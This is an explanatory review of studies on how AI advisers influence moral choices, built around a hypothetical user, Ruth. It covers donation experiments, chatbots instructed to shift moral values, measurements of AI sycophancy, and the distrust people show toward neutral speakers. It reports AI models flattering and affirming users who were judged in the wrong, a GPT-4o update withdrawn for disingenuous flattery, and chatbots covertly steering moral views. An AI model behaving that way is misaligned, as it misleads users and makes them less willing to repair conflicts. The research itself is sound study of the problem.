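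People in the two advice groups had also said before the conversation how much they planned to give, so the researchers could make a more sensitive comparison by adjusting for initial generosity. Giving still did not differ significantly between people advised by an AI and those advised by a human. In a further analysis, the data were about two to six times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed, which is only weak to moderate evidence that advice had no effect.

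The transcripts suggest that ChatGPT had so little effect, despite its high ratings, because it usually affirmed what users already planned to do. 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the user's plan, either openly or by building their advice on it, compared with 47% of the human advisers. None of the AI advisers challenged the plan outright, and only 3% of the human ones did. ChatGPT did write more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the human advisers, and it more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. It also named an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the humans.

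Maier and colleagues argue that the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their views. Its answer to the direct question was to donate everything. If it had pressed that answer on people who planned to give £25, they might have donated more, or they might have found it preachy and liked it less. Participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable also tended to see it as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers.

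Among people advised by the AI, those who found the advice more convincing also reported that it had changed their minds more (r = 0.35). Trustworthiness ratings were more weakly correlated with reported change (r = 0.17). Both correlations rely on people's own reports of what changed their minds.

The human advisers didn't change average donations either, so the result doesn't show that AI is unusually bad at influencing people. A few minutes of conversation with anyone may be too little to change how generous people are. The advice might also have influenced individuals without changing the average. If one person gave £20 more after the conversation and another gave £20 less, the two changes would cancel out.

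### Personal advice that people say they followed

Outside experiments on charity, people often report acting on AI advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice.

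In the control group, whose members had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is substantial, but the high figures in both groups suggest that many people will say they followed advice when it was easy to follow or matched what they already meant to do. For instance, someone who was already planning to see a doctor can truthfully say that she followed advice to see one. The researchers did not observe what people did.

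However, even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the overall share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Following the advice doesn't seem to have helped people much. Those who discussed their problems felt temporarily worse than those who talked about hobbies, and the two groups' well-being did not differ at the follow-up.

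Most of this advice was practical, and people may treat a suggestion about sleep differently from a verdict on whether they have wronged a friend. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who discussed relationships, where moral questions seem most likely to arise, were about as likely to follow the advice as those who discussed health.

### Chatbots instructed to change moral views

In two studies from 2026, researchers deliberately instructed chatbots to push people's moral views in a chosen direction.

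The smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), involved 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. They rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants spoke to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether people prefer cats or dogs.

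When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average among everyone who returned fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The ratings did not change significantly between the conversation and the follow-up, so it is safer to say that the effects lasted than that they strengthened. The researchers report that they strengthened, but only the standardized effect sizes grew over the two weeks.

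The chatbot had less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. Punishment ratings shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversations, but this overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers looked at each direction separately, ratings had changed significantly only where the chatbot had argued for stricter standards, and only at the follow-up, when they were higher. The researchers think the effect on punishment was weaker because they had told the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment. If so, persuading Ruth that benefit fraud is more serious than she thought might not make her want a harsher penalty for her brother.

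A problem with this design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings are often partly due to chance, so a second rating tends to be more moderate anyway, an effect known as regression to the mean. The control ratings stayed at about 5.4, but that average mixed high and low ratings, whose movements towards the middle could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, talking to any chatbot about a case for five minutes might moderate people's views, and the control group didn't test this because its conversations weren't about the cases.

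The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it as much as a neutral one.

#### Rule-based and utilitarian chatbots

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change how people reason across many cases. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one from utilitarian principles. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and answered them again. Two weeks after that, they answered them alone again.

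The researchers scored people's answers with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm overall, so a utilitarian would accept it and a rule-follower would reject it. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both would reject it. The standard formulas are:

- Utilitarian score (U) = share of harmful acts rejected when they do too little good − share rejected when they do more good than harm
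- Rule-based score (D) = share rejected when they do more good than harm ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that do too little good and six of the ten that do more good than harm has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a rule-based score of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. Scoring the two separately matters because a person can care strongly about both rules and consequences.

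Each chatbot raised the score for its own kind of reasoning and left the other score about the same. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on the rule-based score and d = 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to d = 0.53 and d = 0.73 but were still clear.

Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalized the chatbots' principles. But people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have just remembered their earlier conclusions. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have been a better test of internalization.

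The second experiment did use new questions. After discussing the dilemmas with a chatbot, or answering them alone, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies on subjects such as euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based scores, and people with higher scores tended to be less willing to vote for the policies. From these two links, Lyu and colleagues estimate that the chatbot indirectly reduced willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot. However, the link between scores and willingness to vote is only a correlation, and an indirect effect doesn't establish that overall support for the policies fell.

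### Stakes, pressure and prior views

People in the donation experiment stood to lose money, while people judging an imaginary trolley case had nothing to lose. Real stakes probably make people more careful, but advice can still influence them. Maier and colleagues describe earlier research with real incentives in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. In other research they cite, human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did.

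The direction of the advice may also matter. Advice to be dishonest for money gives people permission to do something that benefits them, whereas following advice to donate means giving something up. In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, selfish advice changed people's answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15. Part of that gap may be because most people started near the altruistic end of the scale and had less room to move towards it.

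How hard the adviser pushes seems to explain the donation result better. In the trolley and laptop experiments, the researchers chose which side the advice would take, regardless of the participant's view. Teng and colleagues had their chatbot argue against almost every initial rating. Maier and colleagues told their AI adviser about the donation decision and asked it to stay on topic, but gave it no view to defend. It mostly went along with people's plans. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right. A direct test would keep the real donation and the same model, and instruct the model to argue for a larger gift in half of the conversations.

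Advice can change a verdict only if it differs from what the person already thinks. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff had people make a decision, read advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. They changed their decisions considerably more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and the results were similar for AI and human advisers. People who found the advice helpful were also more likely to revise their decisions, although they may have called it helpful because it had persuaded them.

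The strength of a person's first opinion probably matters too. In Ikeda's study, advice changed participants' judgments on the switch problem, where they were evenly divided, but not on the bridge problem, where most opposed pushing the stranger. However, Krügel and colleagues found that advice changed many people's judgments on the bridge problem, so advice can change even a widely held view.

Ruth has told the assistant that she is inclined to keep quiet about her brother. A chatbot that argues for reporting him might change her mind, but one that behaves like Maier and colleagues' adviser probably wouldn't. The second chatbot could still do harm, because agreement can affect what people do next. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to apologise after an AI took their side in a conflict.

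## How agreeing with the user raises an assistant's credibility

If an assistant tells Ruth she is right to keep quiet about her brother, she will probably trust it more than one that tells her to report him. She may also think the assistant that agreed with her judged her case impartially.

### Social sycophancy

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether models agree with users' explicit claims, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model excessively affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user says. For example, if Ruth writes that she was wrong to keep quiet, the assistant can affirm her action by disagreeing and telling her she did what was right for her.

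An assistant's warmth is separate from whether it agrees with the user. It could kindly tell Ruth that she should report her brother, or coldly tell her that she needn't. Agreement is sycophantic only if the assistant would have given a different verdict had she leaned the other way. Such questions have no answer key, so Cheng and colleagues used the judgments of uninvolved people as their benchmark.

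### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, each with a human reply.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, all by people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

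Their main measure was the action endorsement rate:

- Action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly approve of the user's action ÷ (replies that explicitly approve + replies that explicitly disapprove)

On the general requests, humans sided with the user 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The Reddit reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". On the harmful actions, which had no human replies for comparison, the models sided with the user 47% of the time on average.

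The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The 51% is weak evidence of sycophancy by itself. The forum had blamed every writer in that sample, so a model that chose between the two verdicts at random would have found about half of them not at fault. The general requests are better evidence that models favour the user, but the endorsement rate leaves out replies that gave no explicit verdict, so for the typical model it covers only 885 of the 3,027 requests. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), also reports the share of all replies that explicitly approved. By that measure, most models still approved more often than humans, but Mistral-7B and Qwen approved less often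 on the general requests.

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer in one of four conflicts posted on Reddit. The forum's users had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

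In the third experiment, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations.

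Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table shows how the average rating differed between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
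|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

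People also thought better of the AI that approved of them. In the first and third experiments, their performance trust in it was 6 to 8% higher and their moral trust 6 to 9% higher, roughly half a point on a 0-to-7 scale. They said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions, though the researchers didn't observe whether anyone did. Across all three experiments, people rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15% higher.

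Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source of a reply detectably changed how right people felt they were or how much they wanted to make amends. Believing that a human had written a reply did raise moral trust by about 1.1 points, while approving replies raised it by about 0.7.

The live chats are more realistic than the imagined conflicts, but it is harder to say that approval misled people in them, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either person. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot told them they hadn't. The chatbot's verdict influenced participants' own verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

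Still, an adviser should normally raise the other person's perspective, and the approving chatbot did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people became less willing to apologise because they heard little about how the other person saw the quarrel.

### Mistaking agreement for objectivity

Participants in the live chats sometimes described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or free from bias, even though it had instructions to take their side. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 paper describes this as frequent, but the count in the 2025 version is modest. Participants' written reflections mentioned objectivity or a lack of bias about as often for approving AI (about 7%) as for disapproving AI (8%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The question was open-ended, so others may have thought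 the AI objective without writing it down.

Believing that an adviser is objective may make its sycophancy more harmful. In the second experiment, approval had a larger effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends when they saw the adviser as more objective. People can discount a friend's support if they know the friend is being loyal, but they have no such reason to discount a ruling that seems impartial.

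The researchers measured perceived objectivity instead of assigning it, however, so people may have called the reply objective because they found it convincing. The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues partly tests this, because the researchers controlled which label people saw. The banner that warned of sycophancy made the chatbot seem slightly less objective (d = −0.11) but did not reliably reduce its influence. The drop in perceived objectivity may have been too small to matter. People who saw the banner also felt just as understood by the chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood.

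#### Neutral replies that sound like approval

None of Cheng and colleagues' three experiments included a neutral reply. They explain that, in practice, people often interpreted "neutral" responses as implicitly affirming.

The researchers had a similar problem classifying the models' replies. Two trained annotators sorted a sample into four categories: disapproval, explicit approval, implicit approval and neutral. They agreed on only 49% of replies, and most of their disagreements were about whether a reply was neutral or implicitly approving. When the only choices were disapproval and explicit approval, they agreed on 84%.

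The line is hard to draw. If a user describes a plan and asks how to carry it out, an assistant that simply answers has accepted the plan. Ruth said she was inclined to keep quiet. If the assistant replies that it doesn't take sides and that only she can know what is right for her family, it gives her no reason to reconsider, and she could easily take the reply as permission. A balanced answer should be harder to misread as permission because it includes the case for reporting him, but Cheng and colleagues did not test one.

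#### Political conversations

People also mistake agreement for a lack of bias when they discuss politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to validate their views, instructed to question them, or given no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

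People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. They enjoyed the validating chatbots more and preferred to use them. Their opinions became more extreme and certain after talking to a validating chatbot, and less so after talking to a questioning one. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

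These ratings of bias are weak evidence of the chatbots' politics. A chatbot instructed to validate its users would argue for gun control with one user and against it with another, and both would tend to think it fair. If a company asked each user whether its assistant was biased, an assistant that told everyone they were right could therefore get excellent ratings.

In the third experiment, some versions of the chatbot gave facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others only validated the view or disagreed with it. People's opinions became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while they enjoyed the chatbot mainly because of the validation. Removing validation from an assistant might therefore make it less pleasant without making it much less misleading.

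In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain mathematically how true but selective evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a user has a hypothesis, h*, about a hidden rule for numbers. An honest source would pick examples, d, from everything the real rule allows (p(d | true process)), while a sycophantic source picks examples that the user's hypothesis predicts (p(d | h*)). If the rule allows any whole number but the user believes it allows only even ones, a sycophantic chatbot might offer 4, 8 and 10. These examples all fit the real rule, but they make the user more confident in the wrong one.

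When Batista and Griffiths tested this with real chatbots, an ordinary GPT model with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's hypothesis. People who used the ordinary model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds (d = 0.24). Moral advice can mislead in the same way. An assistant could give Ruth only true considerations, such as the harm to her brother's children and the risk of a family rift, and still leave her too sure that she should keep quiet.

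### When flattery lowers trust

Agreement doesn't always make a chatbot more credible. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had help from standard ChatGPT and half from a version built to agree with whatever they said. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it afterwards. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answers throughout. With the agreeable version, only 29 of 50 did, and trust in language models fell.

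Half the participants never learned the correct answers. Of these, 16 followed the agreeable chatbot on all three questions, yet 15 of them said it was not reliable or accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated. The questions also had correct answers, so a chatbot that repeated a person's guess was obviously no use, whereas Ruth has no such test for advice about loyalty.

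Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied a matter of opinion instead. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that first outlined the benefits and risks and then asked for their view. After that, it either adopted the person's view or continued to present both sides. It also either praised the person or kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

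| Tone | Adopted the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed more authentic when it came to agree with people in a neutral tone, but less authentic when it also praised them. Sun and Wang estimate that trust rose and fell with authenticity. They suggest that people accept a single friendly signal but become suspicious when several appear together. The pattern was only just statistically significant and needs replicating, but Cheng and colleagues found a similar hint in their first experiment, where approval raised moral trust less when the reply was also warm.

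Flattery therefore seems to backfire when people notice it. Carro's chatbot agreed with every guess, and Sun and Wang's praised people while visibly abandoning its balanced position. Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot took the user's side from the start and gave reasons, so its flattery was less noticeable. More agreement also doesn't necessarily bring more trust. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people trusted the default model more than one instructed to be objective, but instructing the model to be more sycophantic didn't increase trust further.

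### Objections to the comparisons

The claim that AI is too agreeable depends on how agreeable an adviser should be. Cheng and colleagues compared the models mostly with highly rated Reddit comments, and with a few replies from professional columnists. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts that their experiments show a causal effect but questions this baseline. Meng argues that people who give advice face to face are also likely to be sycophantic, and that online comments may not capture how they behave.

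This objection is reasonable, because a stranger on Reddit loses nothing by telling Ruth that she is helping a fraudster and may win votes for being blunt. Her best friend would probably be gentler. The general requests are also a poor sample of moral problems, since 61% came from a Reddit forum for everyday tips.

In their response, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as an external and neutral source. They report similar results with the judgments of paid online workers. They say it is an open question whether friends and relatives would agree more or less than strangers.

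The three experiments compared approval with disapproval rather than AI with humans, so the baseline matters less for them. But their participants were all English speakers in the US, and people elsewhere may expect different things from an adviser.

#### Agreement compared with neutrality

A bigger problem is that the experiments have no neutral condition. If people trust an approving chatbot more than a disapproving one, the difference may come from approval raising trust, disapproval lowering it, or both.

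*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o tends to affirm users even without instructions to, so a second step removed any validating language from its replies.

Agreement made chatbots more appealing in two studies. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), but not for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). In the other, a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used a sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used a neutral one. They also became less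 satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

The evidence that agreement distorts people's judgment is weaker when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, though they felt more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. In a separate experiment on interpersonal conflicts with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but these results suggest that part of the difference between approval and disapproval in the earlier experiments came from criticism making people doubt themselves.

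People may also recognise objectivity better when they can compare chatbots, which someone who uses a single assistant cannot do. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, typically because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

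### How user approval can train sycophancy

Training a model on people's ratings will make it more agreeable if people rate agreement highly. People may then use and approve of the model more, which gives the developer more reason to keep training it this way. Meng calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on user preferences.

There is good evidence that users prefer approving replies. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated such replies more highly in all three experiments, and the preference can extend to conversations that may do harm. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues on conversations that could lead users towards false beliefs or actions against their own values. Users rated these conversations more highly than ordinary helpful ones.

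The evidence that such ratings have made deployed models more sycophantic is less direct. The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because the model had become too flattering. According to Sun and Wang, the company acknowledged that optimizing for short-term user satisfaction had produced "overly supportive but disingenuous responses". Cheng and colleagues think the same process has probably shifted other models, but they tested only finished models, so they could not determine what had made them agreeable.

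OpenAI's decision also shows that developers sometimes act against sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will be enough, because agreement attracts users, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and less useful. Tone and verdict were separate in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, which gives some reason to think that developers can limit this problem, for example by having an assistant disagree with Ruth kindly.

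Developers who rely on user ratings may also remove only the sycophancy that users dislike. Obvious flattery can lower trust, so training on approval should discourage it. But a calm, well-argued reply that supports whatever the user thinks would still earn high ratings, and users would be more likely to mistake it for an objective opinion.

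## Why people distrust other people who stay neutral

Research on how people judge each other suggests that staying neutral on a moral question can reduce trust more than open disagreement does. If a developer has an assistant decline to take a side, to avoid either flattering Ruth or contradicting her, she might therefore trust it less than if it had openly disagreed with her.

### Neutrality as hidden disagreement

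The main evidence comes from *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022), which reports 11 experiments with 4,383 people. In the first, participants read about a public figure who was asked about a divisive issue, such as a county judge asked about abortion. He replied that the issue was complex and that he couldn't take a side. Some participants were told that his audience was mostly liberal, and others that it was mostly conservative. They then guessed his real view on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). On average, they guessed that he disagreed with his audience (+1.11 when it was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative).

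The same neutral statement made a speaker seem conservative in front of liberals and liberal in front of conservatives. If he agreed with his audience, he could truthfully say so and please them, so staying neutral suggests that he disagrees.

In another experiment, 401 participants read about a businessman who might run for office and is asked whether American football players should have to stand for the national anthem. He either declines to take a side or disagrees with most of his audience. Participants' ratings of his sincerity, trustworthiness and honesty averaged 3.48 out of 7 when he stayed neutral and 5.39 when he disagreed. The gap was almost as large among participants who shared the audience's view (3.25 against 5.01), even though he was contradicting them too. However, these participants weren't significantly more willing to vote for him when he disagreed than when he stayed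 neutral.

Silver and Shaw also tested whether the distrust affects behaviour when money is at stake. They asked 600 Americans whether ordinary citizens should be allowed to own guns and showed each of them a partner's response. Each pair then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to betray the other.

| Partner's response | Trust (1 to 7) | Participants who cooperated |
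|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 5.27 | 90.1% |
| Disagreed | 5.07 | 72.7% |
| Declined to take a side | 4.20 | 70.5% |

People trusted the neutral partner much less than the one who disagreed, but cooperated with both about equally often. The distrust was clearer when 402 other people had to choose between two partners. 61% chose the partner who disagreed with them over the one who had declined to take a side.

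Giving a reason for staying neutral increases trust. In an experiment with 548 people, a new acquaintance at a social gathering says she would rather not take sides on gun control. Trust averaged 4.46 if she gave no reason, 4.97 if she said she saw good arguments on both sides and 5.04 if she said she didn't know enough. Trust was highest, at 5.29, if she openly disagreed, although the difference between disagreeing and saying she didn't know enough could be due to chance. Saying she didn't know enough also made her seem much less competent, while saying she saw good arguments on both sides made her seem better informed than disagreeing did.

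Silver and Shaw argue that people distrust neutrality when it looks like a strategy for hiding an opinion, not because they dislike moderate views. The best evidence is an experiment about a political candidate who won't take a side on border security. Trust in her averaged 3.04, but rose to 5.02 when participants also learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral.

A similar experiment gave weaker support. People trusted a neutral judge more if he was about to retire (3.86) than if he was seeking re-election (3.19), which is consistent with their looking for a strategic motive. But their belief that he was hiding disagreement accounted statistically for only about a quarter of that difference.

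### Less honest, but not less moral

Gabrielle Adams, Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles found a similar penalty in 11 studies in North America. According to Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, people rated those who claimed neutrality on controversial issues about as immoral as those who openly disagreed with them. In one study, 605 people imagined a holiday dinner at which a guest gives a view on a proposed site where people could inject drugs safely. Other studies used a Facebook post and a politician's statement, both about affirmative action. The supplement to the paper, *Indifferent or Impartial?*, gives separate ratings for morality and honesty, from 1 to 7:

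| Speaker | Rating | Agreed with participant | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook user | Moral | 4.71 | 4.20 | 3.97 |
| Facebook user | Honest | 5.11 | 4.14 | 4.64 |
| Politician | Moral | 5.42 | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Politician | Honest | 5.50 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| Dinner guest | Moral | 5.23 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| Dinner guest | Honest | 5.46 | 4.56 | 5.21 |

In all three studies, neutral speakers seemed about as moral as those who disagreed, but less honest. Silver and Shaw probably found a bigger penalty because their trust scale measured sincerity, trustworthiness and honesty, and neutral people do worst on honesty.

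The penalty for staying neutral also has limits. When the question was about online courses, which few people consider a moral issue, people judged a neutral acquaintance to be about as moral as one who agreed with them. In a study of 1,500 people on affirmative action and vaccine mandates, participants rated a neutral colleague as more moral than one who disagreed with them. That advantage disappeared when participants learned that the colleague wanted to impress people at work.

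Adams and colleagues doubt that hidden disagreement explains the penalty. On average, their participants placed the neutral person's real view near the middle, and the penalty remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But Silver and Shaw's participants knew what the audience thought, so they could work out which opinion the speaker might be hiding, whereas a Facebook post gives fewer clues. The adjustment is a weak test of Silver and Shaw's explanation because, according to the supplement, it was for how much the speaker seemed to support the policy, not how much he seemed to disagree with the participant.

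People may also distrust someone who stays neutral because that person seems not to care. When the researchers analysed possible explanations for the dinner guest's ratings one at a time, apparent apathy accounted for the largest part of the penalty and strategic motives for none of it. The result for strategic motives changed when the researchers analysed all the explanations together, so the study doesn't settle how much those motives matter.

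Apathy would also explain distrust when there is little to hide. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders’ interpersonal trust*, asked 143 Chinese schoolchildren aged 11 to 13 about a class monitor whose classmate had been loud during a class meeting. Trust in the monitor averaged 3.94 out of 5 if he condemned the behaviour, 2.53 if he neither condemned nor praised it, and 2.41 if he praised it. The last two ratings did not differ significantly. But monitors are supposed to keep order, so the children may have distrusted the neutral monitor for neglecting his job. They might trust a neutral classmate more if he had no such duty.

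### How people mean neutrality and how others read it

People who stay neutral often expect others to respond well. Silver and Shaw asked 495 people to imagine they needed their colleagues' trust to win a promotion but disagreed with them about politics. If politics came up at lunch, 63% said they would try to stay out of it. Three-quarters thought a short refusal to take sides would win more trust than a fuller explanation, although giving reasons had helped the acquaintance at the social gathering.

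Many people who stay neutral in public have an opinion in private, so observers who suspect this will often be right. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral* reports that 59% of participants in one study would claim to be neutral on affirmative action in a workplace conversation, but only 23% actually were. It also reports that most of about 100 public relations professionals would advise a client to be neutral in a media interview about safe injection sites.

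People are less reliable at judging why someone else stays neutral. Adams and colleagues had 400 people recall a time when either they or someone else had claimed to be neutral. People more often attributed their own neutrality to indecision and other people's to strategy. Those recalling their own neutrality also overestimated how convincing it would be. Ruttan's explanation is that people know their own reasons but have to guess at everyone else's. Some of the gap may also come from memory, since another person's evasiveness is probably easier to remember than their honest doubt.

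People may judge someone who says "I'm neutral" more harshly than someone who leaves the conversation. In a study about immigration, participants rated a colleague who opted out of the discussion at 5.48 for morality, close to the 5.74 for one who agreed with them and well above the 4.44 for one who claimed neutrality. This seems to conflict with Silver and Shaw's finding that saying "I'd rather not take sides" lowers trust. The setting may matter, because people expect colleagues to avoid politics more than they expect friends to.

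### People who prefer neutrality

Some people think well of neutrality. Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues (2025), in *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality*, measured the preference for neutrality as a personality trait in studies with a total of 1,873 people. Their questionnaire includes the statement that there is "something noble" about staying in the middle on controversial topics. Among 643 Canadian students, the average score was 2.92 out of 5, just below the midpoint.

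Preferring neutrality is different from wanting to hear both sides, and the two were unrelated among the students (r = 0.01). Students who wanted to hear both sides tended to be more aware that they might be wrong (r = 0.40), while those who preferred neutrality tended to be slightly less aware of this (r = −0.21). Laura Wallace, one of the researchers, says in Goizueta Business School's *Expert Insight* that people with a strong preference for neutrality think better of neutral people. They also find the same information more persuasive when it is labeled "neutral" rather than "extreme".

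These results don't contradict Silver and Shaw's, because the students compared people who openly held moderate opinions with people who held extreme ones, and nobody in the descriptions was avoiding a question. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which people who expressed mixed feelings on controversial topics seemed more competent, but Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence*, reports evidence that such people may suffer socially.

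### Whether the distrust carries over to AI

Suppose an assistant tells Ruth that it doesn't take sides on whether she should report her brother. Silver and Shaw's explanation predicts that she will distrust it only if she believes three things:

- The assistant has an opinion.
- It is hiding that opinion.
- It has a strategic reason to do so.

Many people see AI as almost mindless, so they may believe it when it claims to be neutral, much as participants believed the candidate after hearing what she had told her husband. But people can expect a system to give a verdict without thinking it has much of a mind. Myers and Everett's participants expected AI to give utilitarian advice, and a user who has seen an assistant judge other dilemmas has reason to think it could judge this one.

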